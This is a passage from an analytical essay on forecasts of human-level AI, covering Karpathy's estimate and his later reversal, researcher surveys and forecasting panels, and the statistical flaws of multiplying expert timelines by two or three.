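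Karpathy also expects AI to keep changing at roughly its past rate. He once rebuilt Yann LeCun's 1989 neural network for reading handwritten digits. He halved its error rate with algorithms developed over the next 33 years, but needed ten times as much data and much longer training to reduce it further. He concluded that algorithms, data, hardware and software all have to improve together, and that none matters much more than the rest.

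Mowshowitz thought this was Karpathy's biggest mistake. He argued that progress doesn't require everything to improve at once, because developers can make up for a weakness in one area by spending more on the others. He also found it "rather crazy" to expect 2025–2035 to resemble 2015–2025, given that investment has grown enormously and AI is already speeding up AI research. Even a modest acceleration would shorten the timeline. Suppose the remaining work would take ten years at the 2025 pace, but the pace doubles every five years. After T years, researchers will have done (5/ln 2)(2^(T/5) − 1) years of work at the 2025 pace, which reaches ten when T is about 6.3.

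In October 2025 Karpathy said that coding agents had been little help with nanochat, which gave him a reason to doubt that AI would accelerate its own development. The agents wrote common kinds of code well but struggled with code that nobody had written before, which is what AI researchers need. When Patel connected this to forecasts of rapid self-improvement, Karpathy agreed that it was why his timelines were "a bit longer". Mowshowitz accepted it as evidence for a longer wait, though he thought that Karpathy had unusually high standards and worked on problems that were unusually unsuitable for coding agents.

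Karpathy wrote on X that his ten-year estimate was five to ten times more pessimistic than the San Francisco AI crowd's, which implies that they expected AGI in one or two years. He still considered himself optimistic compared with people who dismiss AI altogether. He told Patel that much of the talk about fast timelines came from companies raising money and people seeking attention. His date now looks fairly central. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Patel reports that the researcher Ege Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040, while Daniel Kokotajlo gives better than even odds that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029.

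Karpathy has hardly any dated forecasts on record to check. In a 2012 blog post, he used a photograph of Barack Obama secretly pressing his foot on a scale while another man weighs himself. To see why it is funny, a computer would have to understand mirrors, scales, and what each person in the picture knows. Karpathy wrote that AI was really far from this, but he didn't say how many years it would take, so the post can't be used to test his ten-year figure. He suspected that a computer might need a body and years of experience in the world. Eleven years later, language models that accept images could explain many scenes of this kind without a body or that experience, so he had overestimated what a solution would require.

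### What he has said since

Karpathy changed his mind about coding agents within about two months. In the interview he had called their output "slop" and said he mostly preferred autocomplete, which finishes lines the programmer has begun. According to *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic* (Alberto, 2026), he wrote on 26 December 2025 that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer, and that he could be ten times more powerful if he learned to combine the new tools properly. By January he had gone from writing about 80% of his code by hand to leaving about 80% to agents. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English* quotes him as saying agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December.

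In February he described asking an agent in plain English to build a dashboard for analysing video. It worked for 30 minutes, solved the problems it ran into and delivered a finished result. He said in The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* that this would have taken him a weekend three months earlier. The agent solved those problems without help, which fits the arithmetic of self-correction. At a conference in the spring he said he couldn't remember when he had last corrected an agent's output, according to the newsletter Analytics Drift. These are one very skilled programmer's impressions, and he didn't measure how often the agents failed.

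In May 2026 Karpathy joined Anthropic to build a team that uses the company's Claude models to speed up research on pretraining, the large first stage of training a model (Buntz, 2026, *Why Anthropic hired OpenAI co-founder and Software 3.0 proponent Karpathy*). He now works on the feedback loop he had doubted seven months earlier. He also has a financial interest in AI's success that he didn't have when he accused others of hype.

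His latest remarks, from October 2026, are even more enthusiastic. He wrote that work that would have taken some of the industry's most experienced people years now takes weeks with the most advanced agents. But only a few people feel "the vertigo of the curve going vertical", and most professionals still see a modest benefit, according to Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*. He also worried that people can't keep up with checking what thousands of agents produce together. Investigators were still piecing together the Hugging Face break-in months afterwards. The march of nines helps explain why checking is so hard. If a thousand agents each take a thousand steps at 99.9% reliability, they make about a thousand mistakes, and somebody has to find the ones the agents don't fix themselves.

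Karpathy did not give a new date for AGI in any of these statements, so his last published estimate is still about 2035. By his own reasoning, it should probably be earlier now, because weak coding agents were one of the reasons he gave for a long wait and he no longer thinks they are weak. His other reasons have changed less, because an agent can write excellent code and still be unable to learn a job the way an intern would.

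Rob Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, uses Karpathy's reversal to show how fast opinion swung, but he finds the evidence behind the swing less decisive than it first appears. Models still struggle with complex real-world tasks. Researchers have tried to measure this by having AI models manage a real café and a shop, where they deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Wiblin considers the gap between tidy and messy work one of the biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. A coding agent can usually run tests that reveal its mistakes, but a café manager who orders the wrong stock may not find out for days.

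## What surveys of researchers and forecasters say

Etzioni's and Karpathy's estimates are each one person's judgement, while a survey combines the judgements of hundreds or thousands of people, so its result depends less on any one person's temperament. Since 2022, the combined dates for human-level AI have become much earlier. But they also differ by decades depending on the wording of the question, and most invited researchers never reply.

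### The surveys from 1972 to 2024

In 1972 Donald Michie, a British pioneer of machine intelligence, asked 67 computer scientists when computers would reach the intelligence of an adult human. Their answers, which he published in 1973, were split about equally between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50, so the middle answer was about 50 years. Nobody gave a probability, so an answer of "50 years" could have been a confident prediction or a guess.

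In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked 549 people by which year HLMI would have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of existing, and 170 (31%) replied. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) summarised the median answers as even odds around 2040–2050 and a nine in ten chance by 2075. The 2040–2050 range reflects differences between the four groups invited. People who had attended AGI conferences sent 72 of the replies, and their median for even odds was 2040. The medians of the other three groups, one of which was the hundred most cited AI researchers, were between 2048 and 2050. The conference attendees probably take an early arrival more seriously than most of their colleagues do, and they made up over 40% of the sample.

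AI Impacts avoids this problem by inviting everyone it can reach who has recently published in leading AI conferences or journals. In 2016 it wrote to 1,634 authors from two machine-learning conferences. Since 2023 it has written to about 20,000 people from six venues. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the questions as nearly identical to those of earlier rounds, so the answers can be compared over time. AI Impacts ran the most recent round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026.

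| Survey | Replies | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | Years away | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 45 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2,052 | 10% | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

Researchers surveyed in 2016 thought HLMI was about as far away as Michie's respondents in 1972 had thought human-level computers were. Grace and colleagues cite a 2017 survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh that asked an almost identical question and got similar medians, 2061 from AI experts and 2065 from roboticists.

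The date barely moved between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then came forward by twelve years in the 2023 survey. The obvious explanation is OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, after the 2022 survey had closed, and of GPT-4 the following March. The 2023 survey was also the first to use six venues, so AI Impacts was partly asking different people. That probably mattered less, because answers about the risk of human extinction stayed much the same.

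The data behind the 2042 figure were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them, according to Portfolio. The researchers answered about a year before coding agents improved enough to change Karpathy's mind, and nobody has asked a comparable sample the same question since. If the trend of the last two rounds has continued, the median would now be earlier than 2042, but that is a guess.

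### Turning the answers into a date

A date such as 2042 from an AI Impacts survey comes from fitting a curve to each respondent's answers and averaging the curves, so it may not be a date that any respondent gave. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement calls.

Fitting a curve affects the estimated date most when that date lies beyond the years respondents were asked about. In 2016 some respondents gave the probability of arrival within 10, 25 and 50 years. Suppose one of them answered 5%, 12% and 23%. A curve with a constant yearly chance of about 0.5% fits these answers almost perfectly and reaches 50% after 135 years, though she gave no estimate for any year after the fiftieth. She may think that if machines haven't managed it in fifty years, they never will. The gamma curves that AI Impacts uses can't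 represent that opinion, because they always rise to 100% eventually. Dates such as 2138 for full automation of labour therefore depend a good deal on the shape of the curve.

Averaging people's forecasts can push the late end of the curve much later while barely changing the median. Suppose three people each expect a constant yearly chance of human-level AI, with medians of 10, 30 and 200 years. Their average curve reaches 50% after about 31 years, close to the middle person's answer, but takes about 350 years to reach 90%, compared with 100 for the middle person's own curve. The early end of an average curve comes mainly from the people with the shortest timelines, and the late end from those with the longest. The median year is therefore the most dependable number on the curve, though it still depends somewhat on the method. When Grace and colleagues compared their survey with Walsh's,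 they used a median of 2057 instead of the 2061 given by the averaged curve.

### How much the wording matters

AI Impacts asks some respondents for the year by which an event has a given probability of happening, and others for the probability that it will happen by a given year. Grace and colleagues found that the form of the question changed the answers to every prediction question they asked, and respondents given fixed years tend to give later dates. People with settled probabilities in mind would answer both forms consistently, so the difference suggests that respondents don't have them.

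A possible reason is that each form makes some answers easier to give. Someone who must name the year by which human-level AI is 90% likely has to commit to it arriving at some point, while someone asked for its probability in 10, 25 and 50 years can give a low number for all three. Psychologists had already documented this difference in other forecasts but hadn't established which form is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues averaged the two to get the published date.

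The difference between forecasts for tasks and for occupations is much larger. Since occupations consist of tasks, full automation of labour ought to come no later than HLMI, but researchers put it later in all four surveys. The gap was 77 years in 2016, 105 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024.

Different people answered the two questions, as *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains, so no individual gave contradictory answers. But AI Impacts assigns the questions at random, so the two groups should hold the same views on average, and having different respondents doesn't explain the gap between their answers. The gap also appears within regions. In 2016, researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI in 30 years and full automation in 104, while those who had studied in North America expected them in 74 and 169.

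The 2016 respondents gave even stranger answers about single jobs. Their median estimate for the automation of AI research was 80 years among those educated in Europe, 109 among those educated in Asia and 124 among those educated in North America. All three are much longer than the 45 years that the whole sample gave for the automation of every task, which would include the tasks in AI research. They expected surgeons to become automatable in 31 to 46 years. The researchers may have thought their own work exceptionally hard, or they may have known it well enough to think of all the parts a machine would have to do.

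Something similar could explain the gap between the estimates for tasks and occupations. People who hear "every task" may think of a typical task, whereas those who hear "every occupation" may think of a particular job that is difficult to automate. Those asked about occupations had also been estimating when particular jobs would be automated, which would strengthen the effect. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large and thinks that differences in definition and wording may be part of it.

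All this suggests that many respondents don't have a firm belief about the date before they are asked. The 2016 survey took about 12 minutes, and the questions on timing were only part of it. In 2023, only about one respondent in ten said they had taken a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The others were mostly producing an estimate on the spot, and it depended on what the question made them think of. The 2024 survey, which got the dates 2042 and 2098 from two versions of nearly the same question, is therefore as much evidence for one as for the other.

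The change in opinion is easier to trust than the dates. If a question's wording biases answers in the same direction each time, comparing two rounds that used the same question removes much of that bias. Between 2022 and 2024, the date for HLMI moved 17 years earlier and the date for full automation moved 66 years earlier. Researchers clearly expect human-level AI sooner than they did before ChatGPT, whichever question they answer.

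### Panels and forecasting websites in 2026

More recent forecasts come from smaller or less carefully chosen groups. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel as computer scientists, economists and technologists. The Institute also puts the same questions to superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, which are mostly about politics and economics.

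According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the superforecasters' median year for AGI in April and May 2026 was 2047, and the experts' was 2050. Both dates use the panel's demanding definition of AGI and are conditional on its arriving before 2100.

It is odd that the panel's dates are later than 2042. The panel's definition of AGI leaves out physical work, and it lets the system fail at a tenth of the tasks in each occupation and cost up to five times as much as a person. A machine that did every task better and more cheaply than people would almost certainly meet that definition, so the panel's AGI should come first. The panel also answered more than a year later, when AI was better. Some of the difference may arise because the panel's AGI has to be on sale, and because AI Impacts tells its respondents to assume that nothing seriously disrupts science. But most of it probably comes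 from asking different people in a different way, so the gap between 2042 and 2050 doesn't show that researchers grew more sceptical in 2025.

The panel's shorter forecasts suggest that its experts, too, answer each question separately. The Institute asked about the longest software task that an AI model would complete four times out of five. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, a doubling about every seven months, and eight hours by 2030. Going from 3.4 to eight hours takes only about one and a quarter doublings, so the doubling time would have to rise to between two and a half and just over three years as soon as 2026 ended. Experts could have a reason to expect such an abrupt slowdown, but it seems more likely that they never compared their two answers. The superforecasters were more consistent, expecting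 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours by 2028, which still implies some slowing. The public did not expect eight hours until 2037.

The forecasting website Metaculus has two long-running questions about AGI. For "weakly general AI", a single system must pass a text-based Turing test, solve at least 90% of a set of Winograd schemas, score as well as the top quarter of students on the mathematics part of the SAT, and learn to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The criteria for the "first general AI system" are stricter. They require a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to expose the machine, very high scores on exam questions and programming problems, and a robot that can assemble a complicated model car from its instructions. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus showed a median forecast of August 2028 for the weaker system, from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032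 for the stronger one, from about 1,900.

These dates are much earlier than the panel's, partly because the task is easier. A system could pass every test on either list and still be unable to do most people's jobs for a week. However, the harder question includes manual work that the panel leaves out. The forecasters also chose to spend their free time forecasting AI on a website, so they may be more excited about AI than the average researcher, or better informed about recent models. The dates alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

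The earliest dates come from a poll by the news site Cybernews at the start of October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports the results for 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. The poll defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. Just over 22% said that AGI already existed, another 24% expected it within two years, and 19% expected it in three to five. Only 4% thought it impossible. The middle respondent therefore expects AGI by about 2031 at the latest. As in Etzioni's 2016 poll of AAAI fellows, respondents chose from ranges of years and gave no probabilities.

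This poll is small, and Playtech gives no response rate, so it can't show what researchers in general believe. It does show how loosely people define AGI. More than a fifth thought AGI already existed, while most of the others, looking at the same AI systems, placed it in the future. 52% thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, and about 66% thought it existed already or would within five years. If everyone answered both questions, at least 18% must have held both views. Unlike Etzioni, these respondents don't take the need for a breakthrough to mean a long wait.

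### Who answers and who doesn't

One in ten of the people invited to the December 2024 survey replied. AI Impacts analysed 1,580 answers after removing people it had invited by mistake. Without further information, with such a low response rate, we can infer very little about the views of those who didn't reply. The respondents' average curve gives a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042. The average among everyone invited could be anywhere from 5%, if all those who didn't reply thought HLMI impossible by then, to 95%, if they were all certain of it.

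Both extremes are very unlikely, but relying on the survey still requires an argument that people who reply resemble people who don't. In 2016 Grace and colleagues looked up the backgrounds of 399 researchers who hadn't replied and found only small differences from those who had in citations, seniority, gender and country. But they also found that citations and seniority did not predict when a researcher expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), so similarity in these traits is weak evidence that the two groups hold similar opinions.

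The country where researchers were educated predicted their forecasts better than any other factor reported. The 44-year difference between those educated in Asia and in North America is more than twice the total change in the HLMI date since 2016. The median forecast was 28 years for researchers educated in China and 76 years for those educated in the United States. These researchers publish at the same conferences and read the same papers, so technical evidence can hardly explain the gap.

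AI Impacts' *FAQ*, by Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, reports that in 2023 researchers who had studied in Asia were only 84% as likely to reply as the average researcher. They still expected HLMI earlier than other researchers did. If half of those invited had studied in Asia, they would make up only 42% of the replies. If the regional gap were still 44 years, their underrepresentation would make the overall date roughly three and a half years too late.

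Researchers may also decline a survey because of their opinion of it. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, read the 2023 questions and chose not to take part. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. He objected to the questions on human extinction, but researchers who decline for the same reason may also expect human-level AI later than their colleagues do, in which case the survey leaves out some of the later dates.

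Grace has a good answer to the claim that researchers who refuse to take part because of their opinions badly distort the results. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 95% of people who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the end. She knows of a few researchers who refused for this reason, and a tiny informal poll suggested that they might be about 10% of those who didn't reply. Since 85% of those invited in 2023 didn't reply, that would make them 8.5% of the total. If all of them gave HLMI no chance by 2047, and everyone else who didn't reply agreed with those who did, the combined probability for 2047 would fall only from 50% to about 46%, and the median would move later by a few years.

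AI Impacts also checked whether its results came mainly from people who worry about AI. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment, 5%, as the whole sample. This comparison doesn't show whether their dates would match the whole sample's too.

Portfolio reports that staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented among the researchers invited to the surveys, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds names. These staff see new models before anyone else and tend to predict the earliest dates. Their careers, and often their shares, also depend on AI's success. Including more of them would probably make the median forecast earlier, but not necessarily more accurate.

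These biases look small next to the effect of wording, which puts the dates for tasks and occupations 56 years apart. Refusals make the HLMI date a few years too early, while low response from researchers educated in Asia and the shortage of company staff make it too late.

### What a rough average can be used for

Some critics say the surveys should not ask for dates, because AI researchers have no valid technical basis for giving them. Grace replies in the AI Impacts FAQ that there is no alternative to guessing. A government that decides to regulate AI now, or to wait, is already acting on a guess about when human-level AI will arrive, and the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than those of whoever is making the decision. She treats the survey numbers as rough estimates that need more careful analysis, and doesn't claim they are reliable.

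Decisions can't wait for a proper theory of AI progress, but surveying a large number of researchers helps less than one might expect. Averaging cancels out people's independent errors but not the errors they share. If each person's error has standard deviation σ and any two people's errors have correlation ρ, the error of the average over n people has standard deviation σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). With ρ = 0.3, asking 20 people reduces this to 0.58σ, and asking 1,580 reduces it only to 0.55σ. AI researchers read the same papers and were all surprised by the same chatbots, so their errors are surely correlated. A survey can therefore measure the average opinion very precisely even when that opinion is far from the truth.

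The surveys are better evidence of what researchers believe than of when human-level AI will arrive. That is still useful, because people often get researchers' views wrong. In 2017, Etzioni said he knew nobody in the field who disagreed with him about the next five years, but the AI Impacts respondents had just given HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within nine years. It is equally mistaken to say today that experts agree AGI will arrive by 2030, or that all serious researchers think it is a fantasy.

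For people who have to prepare, the year with a 10% chance may matter more than the median, just as a town builds its flood defences for a bad year rather than an average one. The 10% date also depends less on the question's wording, at least when the gap is measured in years. In 2016 the 10% dates for HLMI and full automation of labour were 2025 and 2036, 11 years apart, while the medians were 77 years apart. In 2023 the 10% dates were 2027 and 2037. The early end of an average curve comes disproportionately from the respondents who expect the earliest arrival, so a 10% chance in the average can mean that a minority of researchers take a very early arrival seriously while most of their colleagues hardly consider it.

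## The rule of doubling or tripling an estimate

The rule of thumb for correcting a forecast of human-level AI is to multiply the number of years the expert says are left by two, three or more. If an expert says in year t that s years are left, the corrected date is t + k × s, where k is the multiplier. In October 2025, Karpathy estimated that ten years were left. Doubling his estimate gives 2045, and tripling it gives 2055. In December 2024, researchers estimated 18 years, or 2042. Doubling their estimate moves the date to 2060, and tripling it moves the date to 2078.

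The rule of doubling or tripling an estimate is informal advice with no known author. People usually apply it to optimistic forecasts, but it changes those the least. Doubling adds two years to a forecast of two years and forty years to a forecast of forty. The gap between the two forecasts grows from 38 years to 76, so the rule doesn't help us decide which one to believe.

### Relatives of the rule

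Douglas Hofstadter gave the idea its most famous form in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Hofstadter's law is that it "always takes longer than you expect, even when you take into account Hofstadter's Law". He brought it up while discussing chess computers. People had once estimated that a computer would be world champion in ten years, and ten years later it still seemed more than ten years away. Taken literally, the law means that any multiplier is too small. That can't be true of chess, since IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 18 years after the book came out.

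Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, used a larger multiplier than most. Asked about human-level AI, he said it would take "at least five times as long as Ray Kurzweil says". Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, has predicted human-level AI by 2029 for many years, and he repeats the date in a talk transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil*, a web page that collects his recent statements. The date implied by Gates's remark depends on when he made it. Emerj's *All Bill Gates' Artificial Intelligence Quotes* places it in an Australian television interview of May 2013, when Kurzweil's date was 16 years off, so Gates meant 2093 or later. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines* lists the remark under June 2016, which would make it 2081 or later. The May 2013 date is probably right, because Emerj names the programme and describes the exchange.

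Karpathy said that he was five to ten times more pessimistic than the San Francisco AI crowd. His multiple compares his own estimate with other people's, so it is not an example of the rule, though it looks similar. Dan Schwarz of the forecasting company FutureSearch, who quotes the remark, liked Karpathy's middle position but thought his own timeline was closer to the crowd's.

By contrast, the British mathematician I. J. Good allowed for being wrong in either direction. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture for IBM, Good (1959) guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2" to develop, according to Muehlhauser (2016), who studied early AI forecasts in their original context. That gives a range of about 13 to 30 years around a central estimate of 20, or from 1972 to 1989. The guess was conditional on someone building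 the machine within a hundred years, which Good thought more likely than not.

John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, was far less certain. In 1977 he said that human-level AI needed conceptual breakthroughs and would take "five to 500 years". In Good's notation, that is 50 years multiplied or divided by ten.

### Why people multiply

The usual justification for the rule is the planning fallacy, a term that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in the 1970s. People underestimate how long their own tasks will take, even when they know that similar tasks overran. In 1994 Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross published a study in which 37 psychology students predicted when they would finish their theses. On average, the students estimated 33.9 days, or 48.6 if everything went as badly as possible, but they took 55.5. That was about 1.6 times their estimate, so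 doubling it would have overcorrected.

Large construction projects can overrun by much more. Berlin's new airport, begun in 2006, was due to open in 2011 but opened in 2020, a realised ratio of nearly 3. The third reactor at Olkiluoto in Finland had a ratio of about 4.5. But these projects are famous because they went so badly, and typical overruns are smaller.

Kahneman and Tversky's work also led to a remedy called reference-class forecasting. A planner finds similar projects that other people have finished, divides the time each one took by the time planned for it, and applies those ratios to her own estimate. If half the projects took at least twice as long as planned, her median estimate should be twice her plan. Doubling an estimate is a crude version of this method, because the listener guesses the typical ratio without looking at any past projects.

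Much of this may not apply to human-level AI. Airport builders know what they have to build. Strikes, faulty wiring and changes of plan can delay them, but they can almost never skip a major part of the work. Researchers facing an unsolved problem don't know all the steps in advance. They may have overlooked obstacles, but they may also have overlooked shortcuts, such as an idea that removes a step everyone thought was necessary. The internal language that Etzioni thought researchers would have to invent may have been such a step.

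The planning fallacy concerns people's predictions about their own work. They tend to overestimate how long someone else will take. Karpathy was running an education company when he gave his ten years, so he was closer to an observer than to a planner. The head of an AI company who announces a date for his own product is much closer to a planner. He may also need to raise money, and planners who need approval sometimes give low estimates on purpose. In one experiment, people who predicted anonymously showed no optimistic bias, which suggests that part of the bias comes from wanting to impress. If that holds for AI, doubling or tripling makes more sense for a chief executive's public promise than for an answer to an anonymous survey.

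Some of the work ahead resembles a construction project. Companies have to build data centres and power supplies, make agents reliable enough to sell, and get regulators to accept them. It is reasonable to expect this work to overrun, but that is a reason to multiply only the part of the estimate that covers it.

It is also hard to choose a reference class of past forecasts. Every forecast of human-level AI that has come due was too early, because human-level AI hasn't arrived. If it arrives next year, everyone who said 2060 will have been far too late, but nobody can count those errors until then. For someone who said "twenty years" in 1980, the wait is already at least 2.3 times the estimate, and nobody knows how much longer it will be. Forecasts of narrower achievements can be too late. In 2022 Gates challenged OpenAI to build a model that could pass the Advanced Placement biology exam,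 an American test for secondary-school students. He expected this to take two or three years, but it took a few months, as Huddleston reports in *Bill Gates*, a CNBC article. Tripling his estimate would have given six to nine years.

### How fast the expert's date must slip

A fixed multiplier can be right year after year only if the expert's date keeps moving later. Suppose that human-level AI will arrive in year T and that the true remaining time is always k times what the expert says. In year t she says (T − t)/k years, so her predicted date is

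t + (T − t)/k = T/k + (1 − 1/k)t.

Each year that passes adds one to t and moves her date 1 − 1/k years later. This slippage is half a year per year for a multiplier of 2, two thirds for 3, and four fifths for Gates's 5.

The table compares two experts who both say "ten years" in 2025. One postpones his predicted date by six months each year, and the other never changes his. A listener doubles every estimate they give.

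| Year | Slipping expert says | Her date | Doubled | Fixed expert says | His date | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10 years | 2035 | 2045 | 10 years | 2035 | 2045 |
| 2030 | 7.5 years | mid-2037 | 2045 | 5 years | 2035 | 2040 |
| 2035 | 5 years | 2040 | 2045 | 0 years | 2035 | 2035 |

Doubling the slipping expert's estimate gives 2045 every time, but doubling the fixed expert's gives 2045 in 2025, 2040 in 2030 and 2035 in 2035, although his forecast hasn't changed. With a multiplier of k, the listener's date moves earlier by k − 1 years each year until it meets the expert's. The listener could avoid this by doubling once in 2025 and keeping 2045, but then his date depends on when he heard the forecast.

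Gates's remark shows how large the contradiction can get. Kurzweil has kept to 2029. In 2013, multiplying the time left until then by five gave a date of 2093. In 2026, it gives about 2041. Although neither man has changed his mind, the corrected date has moved 52 years earlier in 13 years.

Gates has since changed his view, though he has given no new multiple. In August 2026 he said that recent improvements in AI had far surpassed his expectations and that Anthropic's Claude Code was now in a meaningful sense better at programming than he was (*Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He told GeekWire that he used to think of losing control of AI as a worry for "many years from now" but was no longer convinced it was that distant.

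A listener who has watched an expert's date for some years can calculate the multiplier from how fast the date slips. If it slips by r years per year, the multiplier is k = 1/(1 − r). A date that never moves gives a multiplier of 1, which means no correction. The multiplier grows without limit as r approaches 1, and at r = 1 there isn't one. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* tested the folk belief that AI is always 15 to 25 years away against a collection of past predictions, and found evidence for it. The pattern comes from different people speaking in different years, but it amounts to slippage of about one year per year for the field as a whole. Doubling can't correct for this, because if the experts always say 20 years, the listener always says 40, and his date recedes as fast as theirs.

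Good's own forecasts slipped even faster. Muehlhauser found that in 1962 Good guessed machines would take over the hardest scientific problems in 1978, and that in 1970 he predicted an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years. The comparison is rough because he described the machine somewhat differently each time, but his date moved back 16 years in eight years. The remaining time he predicted grew from 16 years to 24, and it would still have grown if both estimates had been doubled or tripled.

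Most experts don't state their dates precisely enough for this calculation. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had predicted something like AGI in two to three years and was still saying two to three years 20 months later. Another commenter disputed that he had moved his date. Taken at face value, the two ranges mean the date slipped by 8 to 32 months, or 0.4 to 1.6 years for each year that passed. The low end corresponds to a multiplier of about 1.7, and the high end doesn't fit any multiplier.

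Slippage also doesn't prove that an expert was biased. A forecaster who gives human-level AI the same 6.7% chance of arriving each year has a median estimate of ten years today, and if it hasn't arrived by next year, her median will still be ten years away. Her date slips by a full year every year, but her probabilities may be exactly right, in which case tripling her estimate would make it worse. Forecasters with other probability curves should usually move their dates later too as time passes without human-level AI, though by less.

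When dates move earlier, r is negative and the multiplier falls below 1. Between 2016 and 2024 the researchers' date for HLMI moved from 2061 to 2042, or about 2.4 years earlier per year, which gives a multiplier of 0.3. Applying that to the 18 years that remained in 2024 gives a date of about 2030. This isn't a reliable forecast, because it assumes that the estimated date will keep moving earlier at the same pace until HLMI arrives. The multiplier also depends heavily on the period chosen, and is 0.75 for 2016 to 2022 but about 0.1 for 2022 to 2024. Still, anyone who thinks that decades of slippage justify tripling today's estimates has to explain why the more recent movement doesn't justify cutting them.

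Over shorter periods, expert estimates don't even move consistently in one direction. Wiblin recorded a video about why so many experts had longer timelines than a year earlier, but by the time he published it, opinion had moved back towards shorter ones.

### Later and less certain are different corrections

Doubling or tripling an estimate makes the predicted date later. People often defend the rule by saying that forecasts of AI are unreliable, but that is a good reason to be less certain of the date, not to move it later.

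A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, shows the difference well. Errors multiply or divide the estimate, as in Good's formula. If the median is m and 80% of the probability lies between m/c and m × c, the chance of arrival within t years is Φ(ln(t/m)/σ), where σ = ln(c)/1.28 and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, an expert might give a median of ten years and an 80% interval from 4 to 25 years.

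| Forecast | Median | 80% interval | Chance within 5 years | Chance of more than 30 years | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's own | 10 years | 4 to 25 | 17% | 6% | 13 years |
| Doubled | 20 years | 8 to 50 | 3% | 29% | 26 years |
| Tripled | 30 years | 12 to 75 | 0.6% | 50% | 39 years |
| Widened only | 10 years | 2 to 50 | 29% | 19% | 22 years |

Tripling the estimate cuts the chance that human-level AI arrives within five years from 17% to 0.6%. A listener who triples it out of doubt ends up more than 99% sure that it won't arrive in that time, while the expert was only 83% sure. Widening the range of likely dates instead raises the chance to 29%, because if the forecast is unreliable, both very early and very late arrival become more likely.

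The rule is partly defensible as a claim about the average wait. Widening the curve leaves the median at ten years but raises the average from 13 years to 22, because the late end stretches much further than the early end. Greater uncertainty therefore makes the expected wait longer, if "expected" means the average. But the average is a poor guide for anyone preparing for AI, because widening the curve also raises the chance of having very little time.

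*When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies this distinction to the danger from AI. Yudkowsky and Soares decline to name a year, but they say that not knowing when such AI will arrive is no reason to think it is far off. They give the example of Szilard, who could foresee the nuclear chain reaction but not the year in which a bomb would be ready.

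Several well-known researchers have widened their estimates instead of multiplying them. *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* collects some of these estimates from 2023. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, both gave a range of 5 to 20 years for superhuman intelligence, which is ten years divided or multiplied by two. Bengio gave it as a 95% confidence interval, and Hinton was less confident. If Hinton's range was an 80% interval, and the remaining probability was split evenly between earlier and later dates, he saw a 10% chance of arrival in under five years, compared with Bengio's 2.5%.

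Uncertainty can also be lopsided. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, expected human-level AI to take several years if not a decade, but said that the distribution had a long tail and that it could take much longer. J. C. R. Licklider, an early computer scientist, gave a similarly lopsided range in 1960. He expected people and computers to work in close partnership for about 15 years before machines could do much of the thinking alone, but wrote that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". A long late tail is reasonable when an unknown obstacle could delay the work for decades, and it barely changes the chance of early arrival.

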